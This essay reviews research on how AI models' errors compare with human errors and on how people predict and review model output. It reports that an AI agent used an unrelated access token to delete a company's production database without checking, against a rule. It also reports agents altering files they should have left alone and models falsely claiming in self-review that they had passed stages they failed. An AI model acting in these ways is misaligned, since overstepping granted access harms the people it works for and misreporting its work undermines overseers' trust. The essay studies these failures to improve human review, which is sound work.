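Python's lists have no `mean` function, so the program stops with an error message. Compare a typical beginner's bug in a program that should add up the same prices:

```python
prices = [4, 7, 9]
total = 0
for i in range(1, len(prices)):
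    total = total + prices[i]
```

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so this loop skips the first price. The program runs without an error message and gives 16 instead of 20.

A person could easily write the first program. NumPy, an add-on to Python, has its own kind of list that does have a `mean` function, and someone who had been using it all week might type the call out of habit, which would be a capture error. The person would see the error message and fix the call within a minute, which may be one reason such errors seem inhuman when a model leaves one in its answer.

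The second program would not appear among the 86,726 failures, because Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Models make errors of this kind too, and the data include those that cause a crash. Reading outside the bounds of a list or a block of memory caused 28% of the crashes in Rust and 60% in C++. In one Java program, the model looked up position i − 2 in a list when i was 1.

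Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most of the models' bugs easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. The hard ones included misunderstandings of the task and forgotten special cases, which were also the most like developers' own bugs. The survey is small and records only impressions, but it fits the two examples. Compilers often catch the errors that are recognizably a model's, so the errors that reach a reviewer will tend to look more human.

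### Agents that edit the wrong file

An agent can make errors in its actions as well as its writing. *WORLDBENCH*, by Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), contains 1,600 simulated office tasks in seven languages, such as filling in a spreadsheet from information in several emails. The researchers added 15 to 20 distracting files to each folder, some with names similar to the right one and some of them outdated copies. For every model, a substantial share of the failures came from changing a file that it should have left alone.

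Editing the wrong file when two have similar names resembles the slip of putting a sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup, because a loose description of the target fits both objects. It could equally be a mistake, as when an agent finds two versions of a budget, wrongly concludes that the newer one is current, and edits the file it intended to edit. We would also need to know how often office workers pick the wrong file in the same folders before calling the agents careless.

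Unwanted changes were common even when the agent did what the user asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, completed 59.3% of tasks, but only 49.2% without altering any other file. The figures imply that it altered other files in 17% of its successful runs and 18% of its failed ones, so a correct spreadsheet is no evidence that the agent left the rest of the folder alone. The other models show much the same pattern.

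### Carrying the wrong state forward

In long tasks, agents often apply the right operation to the wrong version of the work. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned real data analyses into *LongDS-Bench*, a set of 68 tasks with an average of 33 requests each. In one task, about films on Netflix, the 18th request temporarily changes the cutoff for a long film, and the 24th asks for scores as they stood at the 12th, before a later penalty. An agent that keeps the temporary cutoff or uses the penalised scores will answer a different question from the one asked, even if its calculations are correct.

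The best of five models answered 48% of the requests correctly. Between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the model, were what Xu and colleagues call long-horizon errors, mainly using the wrong state or building on an earlier wrong result. Models did better at setting up an analysis than at revising it, and did worst at returning to an earlier version. People also forget to undo temporary steps, like the junior doctors who left the tourniquet on the patient's arm. But the agent still had the earlier requests in its context, so it hadn't lost the information the way a person does.

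Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task, a drop that resembles severe fatigue but could also come from early errors carrying over into later requests. The average request depended on about three earlier ones. If each of three earlier results has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three will be right only 51% of the time, even if the agent works as well as ever. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in the running-sum experiment by checking whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total. The data analyses had fixed reference answers, so one early error could count against the agent many times. Self-conditioning or longer contexts may also have contributed to the decline, but the overall figure can't separate these causes.

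### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

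To do that, it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed data to be deleted. A single command deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold PocketOS's live data and its backups. The latest backup stored elsewhere was about three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

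Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. If that is what happened, this was a knowledge-based mistake, because the situation was unfamiliar, the agent misunderstood the system, and it did what it set out to do. But a model's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive actions that nobody had requested. James Reason classified deliberate rule-breaking separately, as violations. It is hard to say whether an agent that acts against a rule in its context has broken it deliberately or failed to apply it.

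Either label attributes the damage to the agent, though it also depended heavily on the setup around it. A tired engineer with the same token could have deleted the same volume. If the token had worked only for web addresses, or the backups had been stored somewhere else, the same wrong guess would have done little damage. If the volume had belonged only to the staging environment, the guess would have been right, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it. Famous incidents are a poor guide to how often agents make such guesses, because we hear only about the wrong guesses that weak safeguards let through.

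### Sorting the records by type of human error

None of these studies classifies errors as slips, lapses or mistakes. ODC sorts defects by the correction they need, so an unused input goes into the same category whether the author forgot it, misunderstood it or had no use for it. Ranaldi and colleagues gave each failed run one label, such as "wrong output", based on how it ended and what the log recorded. Such categories help people decide what to fix, but they can't show whether an error came from inattention or a false belief.

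Even visible symptoms are hard to classify. Nogueira and colleagues had two experts label 300 crashes using the code, the error message and the input. The experts' agreement was well short of perfect (kappa about 0.62). The language model that then labelled the whole collection tended to choose an out-of-bounds error when the message showed only a general memory fault. The researchers had decided against ODC because it was designed for human-written software and has no separate category for compilation errors. Applying a classification of human error would be harder, because the labellers would also have to infer what the model that wrote the code was trying to do.

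At present, human error types are not a reliable way to sort these records. Finished code is the hardest to sort because it rarely shows the plan behind it. Agent logs are more promising because they often include a stated plan before each action, and researchers can restore the files and rerun the agent from the same point, which nobody can do with a person. For example, an agent might name the right budget file and then edit a different one. "Slip" is a fair description if the agent picks the right file in 19 of 20 reruns, but a mistake or an ambiguous instruction is more likely if it picks the wrong one nearly every time. Two people who don't know how the run ended should label each case separately, and any published claim about what share of an agent's errors are slips should include how often the two agreed.

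## What people expect models to get wrong

Few users can rerun an agent 20 times to find out what kind of error it made. They judge it as they would a colleague, by generalising from the errors they have seen. This works fairly well with people because their abilities tend to be correlated. For example, someone who is good at algebra is usually good at arithmetic.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes this reasoning with a simple model in which success depends on a person's ability and the task's difficulty. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, while failing a hard one is weak evidence. Suppose strong pupils fail an easy sum 2% of the time and a hard sum 50% of the time, while weak pupils fail them 30% and 90% of the time. If a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, failing the easy sum raises the chance that they are weak from 50% to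 94%, while failing the hard one raises it only to 64%.

People also tend to misunderstand things in consistent ways, as the pupils with faulty subtraction rules did, so a few questions are often enough to find the error. People often hesitate when unsure, which gives a listener some warning.

### Whether abilities go together in models

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. But this compares models with one another, and newer, larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. It doesn't show whether one model's failure on a task makes it more likely to fail on another, which is what someone using that model needs to know.

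There are exceptions even between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations may be based on as few as five models.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each of seven models could use the concepts it could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they misjudged about 28% of examples when asked whether the concept applied, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they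 didn't rhyme.

The paper argues that no human would give such a combination of answers. That claim is too strong, because it depends on people being able to use the concepts they can define, and plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. The seven models are also old by now. Still, a good explanation from one of them was clearly not a reliable sign that it would do good work.

### Generalising from one answer to another

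In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) carried out the founding study of how people use what they have seen of a model to predict how it will do on new tasks. They call this the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

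For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that were more likely to change them. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would have little effect on expectations about arithmetic. A wrong answer to an easy question about colours would affect expectations about a difficult chemistry question, while a right one would hardly matter. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

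A model can fail a problem that we would sensibly expect a person to solve, given their other answers. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model would solve an arithmetic problem, but Llama 2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions and failed an almost identical one.

A more capable model can therefore do worse on the tasks people choose to give it. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three types of problem. If the types are equally common, the second model will be right two thirds of the time, while the first, used only for arithmetic, will always be right.

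To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight given to errors. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. When α was 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure it will be correct, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

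This reversal is much less alarming than it sounds. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, not on how many there are. A score of 0.379 means people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. If Alpaca failed half the questions and GPT-4 a fifth, misplaced confidence would do more than twice as much damage with Alpaca. The beliefs in this part of the study were also BERT's predictions, for a sample of 500 pairs, so a difference of one percentage point may mean nothing.

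The study's best evidence is about people, who generalise from a model's answers much as they would from a person's. It is still unclear whether this misleads them more as models improve. The study does not seem to have been repeated directly with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux tested one part of this habit, the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people scored 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though the effect was half as strong as when they predicted a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

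In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems the researchers had selected and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always using the AI.

| Final choice | AI with a name and a human style | AI presented as a "black box" |
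|---|---|---|
| AI for both sets | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

Presenting the AI as less human helped people use it well, but the two groups had only 59 and 58 participants, and the researchers changed several things at once, including the AI's name, the way its text appeared and its description. They had also chosen problems on which people were especially likely to overuse the AI.

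The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about baby food are equally useless, but the first is an understandable misreading and the second is much stranger. Of the participants who saw strange errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so the strange errors gave people too low an opinion of it.

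People are sometimes right to expect models to struggle with what humans find hard. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on experiments that human experts rated as easier to predict, while their stated confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. The Dutch word puzzles described earlier showed a similar pattern, but van Noord and Voors found no single reason why GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the puzzles that all three people missed. A user could not have identified those puzzles beforehand.

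### What the public expects

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, 18% said rarely, and 2% said never. People who were very familiar with the technology were more likely to say that mistakes are frequent.

The survey also asked about five kinds of error: wrong facts, invented things, statements that experts would reject, typos or bad grammar, and failures to follow instructions. A majority said that each kind happens at least sometimes. Respondents rated wrong facts and statements that experts would reject as the most common, with 21% saying that each happens often. For typos and bad grammar, the sort of error a careless human writer makes, 11% said often, 43% sometimes and 30% never.

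These categories describe what errors look like, which is of limited help in deciding where to look for them. Some respondents wanted to know where to look, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check the output at least sometimes. A quarter said they compare it with other sources, usually through a search engine. Others ask an expert or follow the links in the answer. Those who don't check mostly said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results.

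About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may miss errors that are hard to spot. They would catch the answer about baby food but not a plausible wrong date. All of these answers are self-reported, and respondents may well have exaggerated how much they check.

### Confidence and fluency

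Readers also judge an answer by how it sounds. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews research in which people took fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In one experiment, participants more readily believed a confident eyewitness than a cautious one until they learned that the confident one was often wrong. Fluency is a useful sign with people because those who speak fluently about a subject often know it, but a language model writes fluently about almost everything.

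*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much readers lose by relying on such cues. Participants read a model's answer with a short explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The table shows the probability that each measure is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5.

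| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities thus contained much information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

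People were also less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely. This suggests that people can make good use of expressions of doubt if those expressions reflect the model's internal confidence.

Participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and those who judged the short answers were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Some of the participants' overconfidence may come from better experiences with models elsewhere, but that wouldn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

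Asking a model how confident it is doesn't recover all of the missing information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although newer Claude models overestimated theirs less. These results, like those on scientific predictions, support Schneier and Sanders's complaint that models state wrong answers too confidently.

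### Hesitation

A reasoning model may write "wait", go back over a step and continue for pages, which looks like hesitation. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared the time people spent on grid puzzles with the length of models' reasoning. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer reasoning, but people and models behaved differently when they failed.

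On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and contained more hedging words even at the same length. On hard puzzles, then, people are more likely to be wrong when they answer quickly, and models when they reason at great length. The contrast was less clear on a third set of reasoning problems, where the models made only five to eight errors each.

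Wang had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle. When Hägele and colleagues ran the same questions many times, the longer half of a model's attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half. Long reasoning therefore seems to be a better sign that a question is hard for the model than that a particular attempt at it is bad.

The length of a model's reasoning can still help identify likely errors. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), setting aside the 20% of questions with the longest reasoning raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 94% on all questions to 97% on the rest, which implies that about 60% of its errors were in that fifth. The method worked less well for OpenAI's o3. Right and wrong answers also overlap a good deal in reasoning length. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median reasoning length for wrong answers was 1.3 to 4.8 times that for right answers across its four benchmarks, but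 that length alone was not enough to judge a single answer.

Words like "wait" and "but" are a less reliable sign that a model is reconsidering. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point in a model's reasoning where it had settled on an answer. Sentences beginning with these words were about as common after that point as before it, so a reader who sees "wait" may think the model is reconsidering when its answer is already fixed.

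### "Context anxiety"

In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), the software company Cognition reported that its programming agent took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as it approached the limit on how much text the model could read, even when there was plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Instructions to keep going worked only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

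The shortcuts unexpectedly stopped when Cognition enabled a version of the model with a limit of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. This is evidence against fatigue, because the work was the same and only the apparent limit had changed. A better human comparison would be someone who rushes because they have misread the clock. Cognition published no measurements, though, so its account is only a plausible observation by experienced users.

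*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test. The researchers gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks take at least 4,095. The researchers used a panel of language models to find statements such as "exceeds my capacity" in the reasoning, and counted a failure as anxiety-driven when a model gave up with such a statement.

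By this definition, anxiety accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It accounted for 11% of failures by Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report. Models overestimated the number of tokens needed by 24% on average when their responses contained such statements, and underestimated it by 19% when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that poor estimates help cause the behaviour. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so whatever made it give up could equally have caused the high estimate.

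It's also unclear how many of the abandoned puzzles the models could have solved. The full solutions would have fit within the models' limits, but a model that makes each move with 99.9% accuracy would complete 4,095 moves without an error less than 2% of the time. Giving up on such a puzzle may therefore be a reasonable response to a low chance of success.

The training experiment is more persuasive. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such statements, which cut the behaviour by more than half. The model also became more accurate than one trained on all the correct solutions. So at least some of the giving up was a habit that training could change. Neither this result nor Cognition's suggests that the models felt worried. "Stopping early because of a wrong estimate" would describe the behaviour better than "anxiety" and would make a remedy easier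 to find.

Newer models may do this less. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. This is weak evidence because it is a customer's testimonial on the seller's website.

### Models' explanations of their own errors

Users often ask a model why it made a mistake, and the reply may sound like a confession from a tired or careless colleague. Such a reply is weak evidence of the cause, as it was in the PocketOS case, because the model can read its earlier output but not a record of the computation that produced it. Its explanation may still be correct, as an outside reader's guess may be.

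Models can also misjudge whether they have failed. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out an unfamiliar physical law in an invented world and then apply it. None of the 15 attempts passed every stage. When the models reviewed their own work, their most common false claim was that they had passed early stages they had failed. Fifteen attempts at one unusual task are limited evidence. People also defend their errors, as participants did in the experiments on everyday reasoning, so an unreliable explanation doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

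### Telling projection from a true likeness

A comparison with people is a projection if it comes from the observer's knowledge of people and doesn't help predict what the model will do. One way to test this is to have users predict the model's results before seeing them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) used a suitable measure, how accurately people anticipate whether a model will succeed on a given question. In one task, teaching people about a model's weaknesses improved these predictions but showed no improvement in the accuracy of people working with the model.

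Suppose reviewers who think of a model as tired predict that most of its errors will be in the last quarter of a long report. If only a quarter of the errors are there, comparing the model to a tired person hasn't helped the reviewers locate errors. If half are there, the comparison is useful for locating errors, but harder material or earlier errors could still be the cause. A fair test would compare the reviewers' predictions with a simple forecast based on the model's past errors and the difficulty of each part.

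To test the cause, researchers have to change something that would affect a person and the model differently. They could make three such changes for the shortcuts that Cognition saw.

| Change | If the shortcuts resemble fatigue | If they depend on the apparent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for an hour and keep the same context | Fewer shortcuts | No difference |
| Raise the apparent limit and keep the same work | Little difference | Fewer shortcuts |
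| Give a fresh model a short task and a low apparent limit | Few shortcuts | Many shortcuts |

Cognition's remedy was an informal version of the second test, and the result fitted the last column. Nobody has published the other two.

Observers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real likeness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against denying that a model has an ability just because the model works differently from a person, or holding it to a standard that people would fail too. People in experiments often get instructions and practice that models don't. If a model and a person make the same errors under the same conditions, and the same changes help both, the comparison is good for predicting errors, even if the internal causes differ.

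## Studies of people checking model work

Human review would catch few model errors if people and models failed on the same items, however careful the reviewer was. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, drawn from eight sets of tasks that resemble overseeing AI. For example, raters decided whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse, and which answers to a question about a country's culture were true.

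Three raters answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares these human answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, but they often failed on different items. People were right on more than a third of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78% of the time. Both were wrong on the other 22% of items, which is more than the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. The researchers had excluded tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in a trial, so these accuracies don't apply to everyday work.

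On the items kept for testing, errors were less correlated between people and models (phi = 0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (phi = 0.60). Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets, so a less accurate checker can be more useful.

Some of the differences followed a pattern. People correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also wrongly called 31 honest reports by a simulated share trader deceptive when people judged them correctly, and people made the reverse error on only two. Such patterns may not help a supervisor decide which work needs a human check. When Shi and colleagues gave a language model written rules, based on patterns from an earlier study, for whether to send each item to a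 person or a model, the results were no better on average than using the model alone.

They also tried choosing between the human and the model answer according to how confident each side was, in 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. The best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever side was better on that task. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to close the gap between 65% and 78%.

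### When a model helps the reviewer

Reviewers usually see the model's answer before they form their own. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help that might have kept raters from simply deferring to the model. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing which it preferred. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

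| Items that people answered correctly | Three candidates from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | From 62.5% to 61.7% | From 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | From 36.7% to 20.6% | From 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

People with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors but did better on the items the model already had right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This is a poor result for reviewers, whose main job is to catch the model's errors.

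These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran each condition as a separate study and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. The assistants also had no web search, while the models in the comparison could use it on two of the sets, so raters didn't always see the answer that the table counts as the model's.

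One item shows how the help could mislead. A simulated trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. Three unaided raters correctly judged that the report wasn't deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's candidates, including an argument that the agent was hiding the real basis for the trade, and all called the report deceptive. The aided raters were less confident than the unaided ones, so they seem to have followed the argument despite having doubts.

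On the deception tasks, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of its smaller questions, which left raters little to do.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their own answer first, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict. They did not test either idea, but they cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw only the evidence it had found.

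### Checking the hard parts

A manager who can't check everything usually checks the parts that people find hard, but models' errors are only partly concentrated there. In most of the comparisons described earlier, the questions that are hard for people overlap only moderately with those that are hard for models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), for example, five French speakers answered questions on the six quiz topics that were hardest for models. Their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance at every level, so the beginner questions on those topics needed checking as much as the expert ones.

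Asking the model which parts were hard is not much better. In the economics exam, Akimitsu found that models could identify the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings otherwise had little relation to their own success.

Suppose a model has processed 1,000 insurance claims and made 40 errors. A person would find 200 of the claims hard and 800 easy. A reviewer has time to check 200 claims and recognises every error in them. In the first case, the errors are distributed as a person's might be, with 30 on hard claims and 10 on easy ones. In the second case, 15 are on hard claims and 25 on easy ones. The table gives the average number of errors the reviewer finds in each case.

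| Claims checked | 30 errors on hard claims, 10 on easy | 15 errors on hard claims, 25 on easy |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hard claims | 30 | 15 |
| 200 claims at random | 8 | 8 |
| 100 hard and 100 easy, each at random | 16 | 11 |

In both cases, checking the hard claims finds the most errors per claim checked. Easy claims can contain most of the errors because there are so many more of them, but a hard claim is still more than twice as likely to be wrong (7.5% compared with 3.1%). A reviewer who has corrected 15 errors in the hard claims may think the work is nearly clean when the easy claims still contain 25 errors, which checking the hard claims could not reveal.

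A random sample finds fewer errors but shows how they are split between hard and easy claims. It will contain about 40 hard claims and 160 easy ones. If the errors are distributed as a person's might be, about six of the eight errors found will be on hard claims. Otherwise, about three will be on hard claims and five on easy ones. Because the sample covers a fifth of the work, five errors on easy claims suggest about 25 among all the easy claims.

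Such small numbers can mislead. If a sample contains eight errors and they are distributed as a person's might be, five or more will be on easy claims less than 2% of the time. If most of the model's errors are on easy claims, two or fewer of the eight will be on easy claims about 2% of the time. Either result would be good evidence of which pattern the errors follow. But three or four will be on easy claims about 30% of the time under both patterns, and then the reviewer has to check more claims. Checking equal numbers of hard and easy claims is a reasonable compromise, since it finds more errors than a random sample and still reveals problems with the easy ones.

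How much to check depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check of a draft takes nine look-ups of three minutes each, and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. The full check takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In the accompanying experiment, the reviewer was another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. With one look-up it caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice what a random look-up would catch. With three it caught 48%, and it needed all nine to catch every error.

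The same problem arises when software chooses the cases for review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-assistance payments in the United States. With the AI's detection rate assumed to be low, 17 jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers checked only the cases it flagged, and 25 did when reviewers also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases. If the AI caught every error it was able to detect, the figures were 21 and 27, because there were still some types of error it could not detect. These results depend on the assumed detection rates, but the reason for checking unflagged cases applies at any of them.

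### Good records, junior colleagues and hesitation

People give more freedom to a colleague with a good record because they assume that the colleague's ability will last and carry over to similar work. The assumption that ability carries over is doubtful for models, which have often explained a concept correctly and then failed to apply it. A long enough record on exactly the same kind of task is better evidence. Twenty checks without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 14%, and a hundred with about 3%, at 95% confidence.

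A model's measured error rate can also become outdated without notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, points out that several model names are aliases, which providers can switch to a newer version. A firm that relies on an error rate measured last spring may now be using a different model. It can address this with little effort by repeating a small random check after every update.

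People often compare AI to a junior colleague. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), researchers asked software engineering students to describe AI's role in their project with a word or metaphor. Three called it a junior developer, and one of them added that this junior developer knows everything. That addition undermines the comparison, because a manager normally expects to be able to see when a junior doesn't know something.

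Treating a model as a junior encourages some good habits, such as reviewing its work and limiting its access to important systems, but it also assumes that the model will learn. Experienced developers interviewed for *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) expected juniors to pick up a team's unwritten rules over time, partly by talking to senior colleagues. A model normally doesn't learn from use, so explaining an error in one conversation does nothing to prevent it in the next unless someone adds the correction to the model's written instructions.

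People who watch for hesitation assume that a model's doubt shows in its wording. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how often its other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase, such as "I think". The test didn't require models to use these phrases as people do, because a reader could still learn what a model meant by "perhaps" if the model always used it at the same level of confidence.

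The hedging phrase a model chose mostly didn't show how confident it was. Within a task, average confidence was similar across phrases, with a typical spread of 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model. The confidence behind a phrase also changed from task to task. Models ranked the phrases fairly consistently, but for most models much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. Whether a model hedges may therefore be a more useful sign of its confidence than which words it chooses.

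A numerical rating works somewhat better. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Agreement among the three human raters scored 0.64 at separating their own right and wrong answers. Stated confidence can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but the rest still need checking because too many wrong answers come with high confidence.

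The experiments on long tasks showed no sign that work tires a model, so they give no reason to let one rest. Starting a fresh context does help, but for other reasons.

### Adding a second reader

If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. Having a second model check the first one's work is cheap and fast, but the same calculation applies only if the two models fail independently.

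Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel of k judges:

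effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

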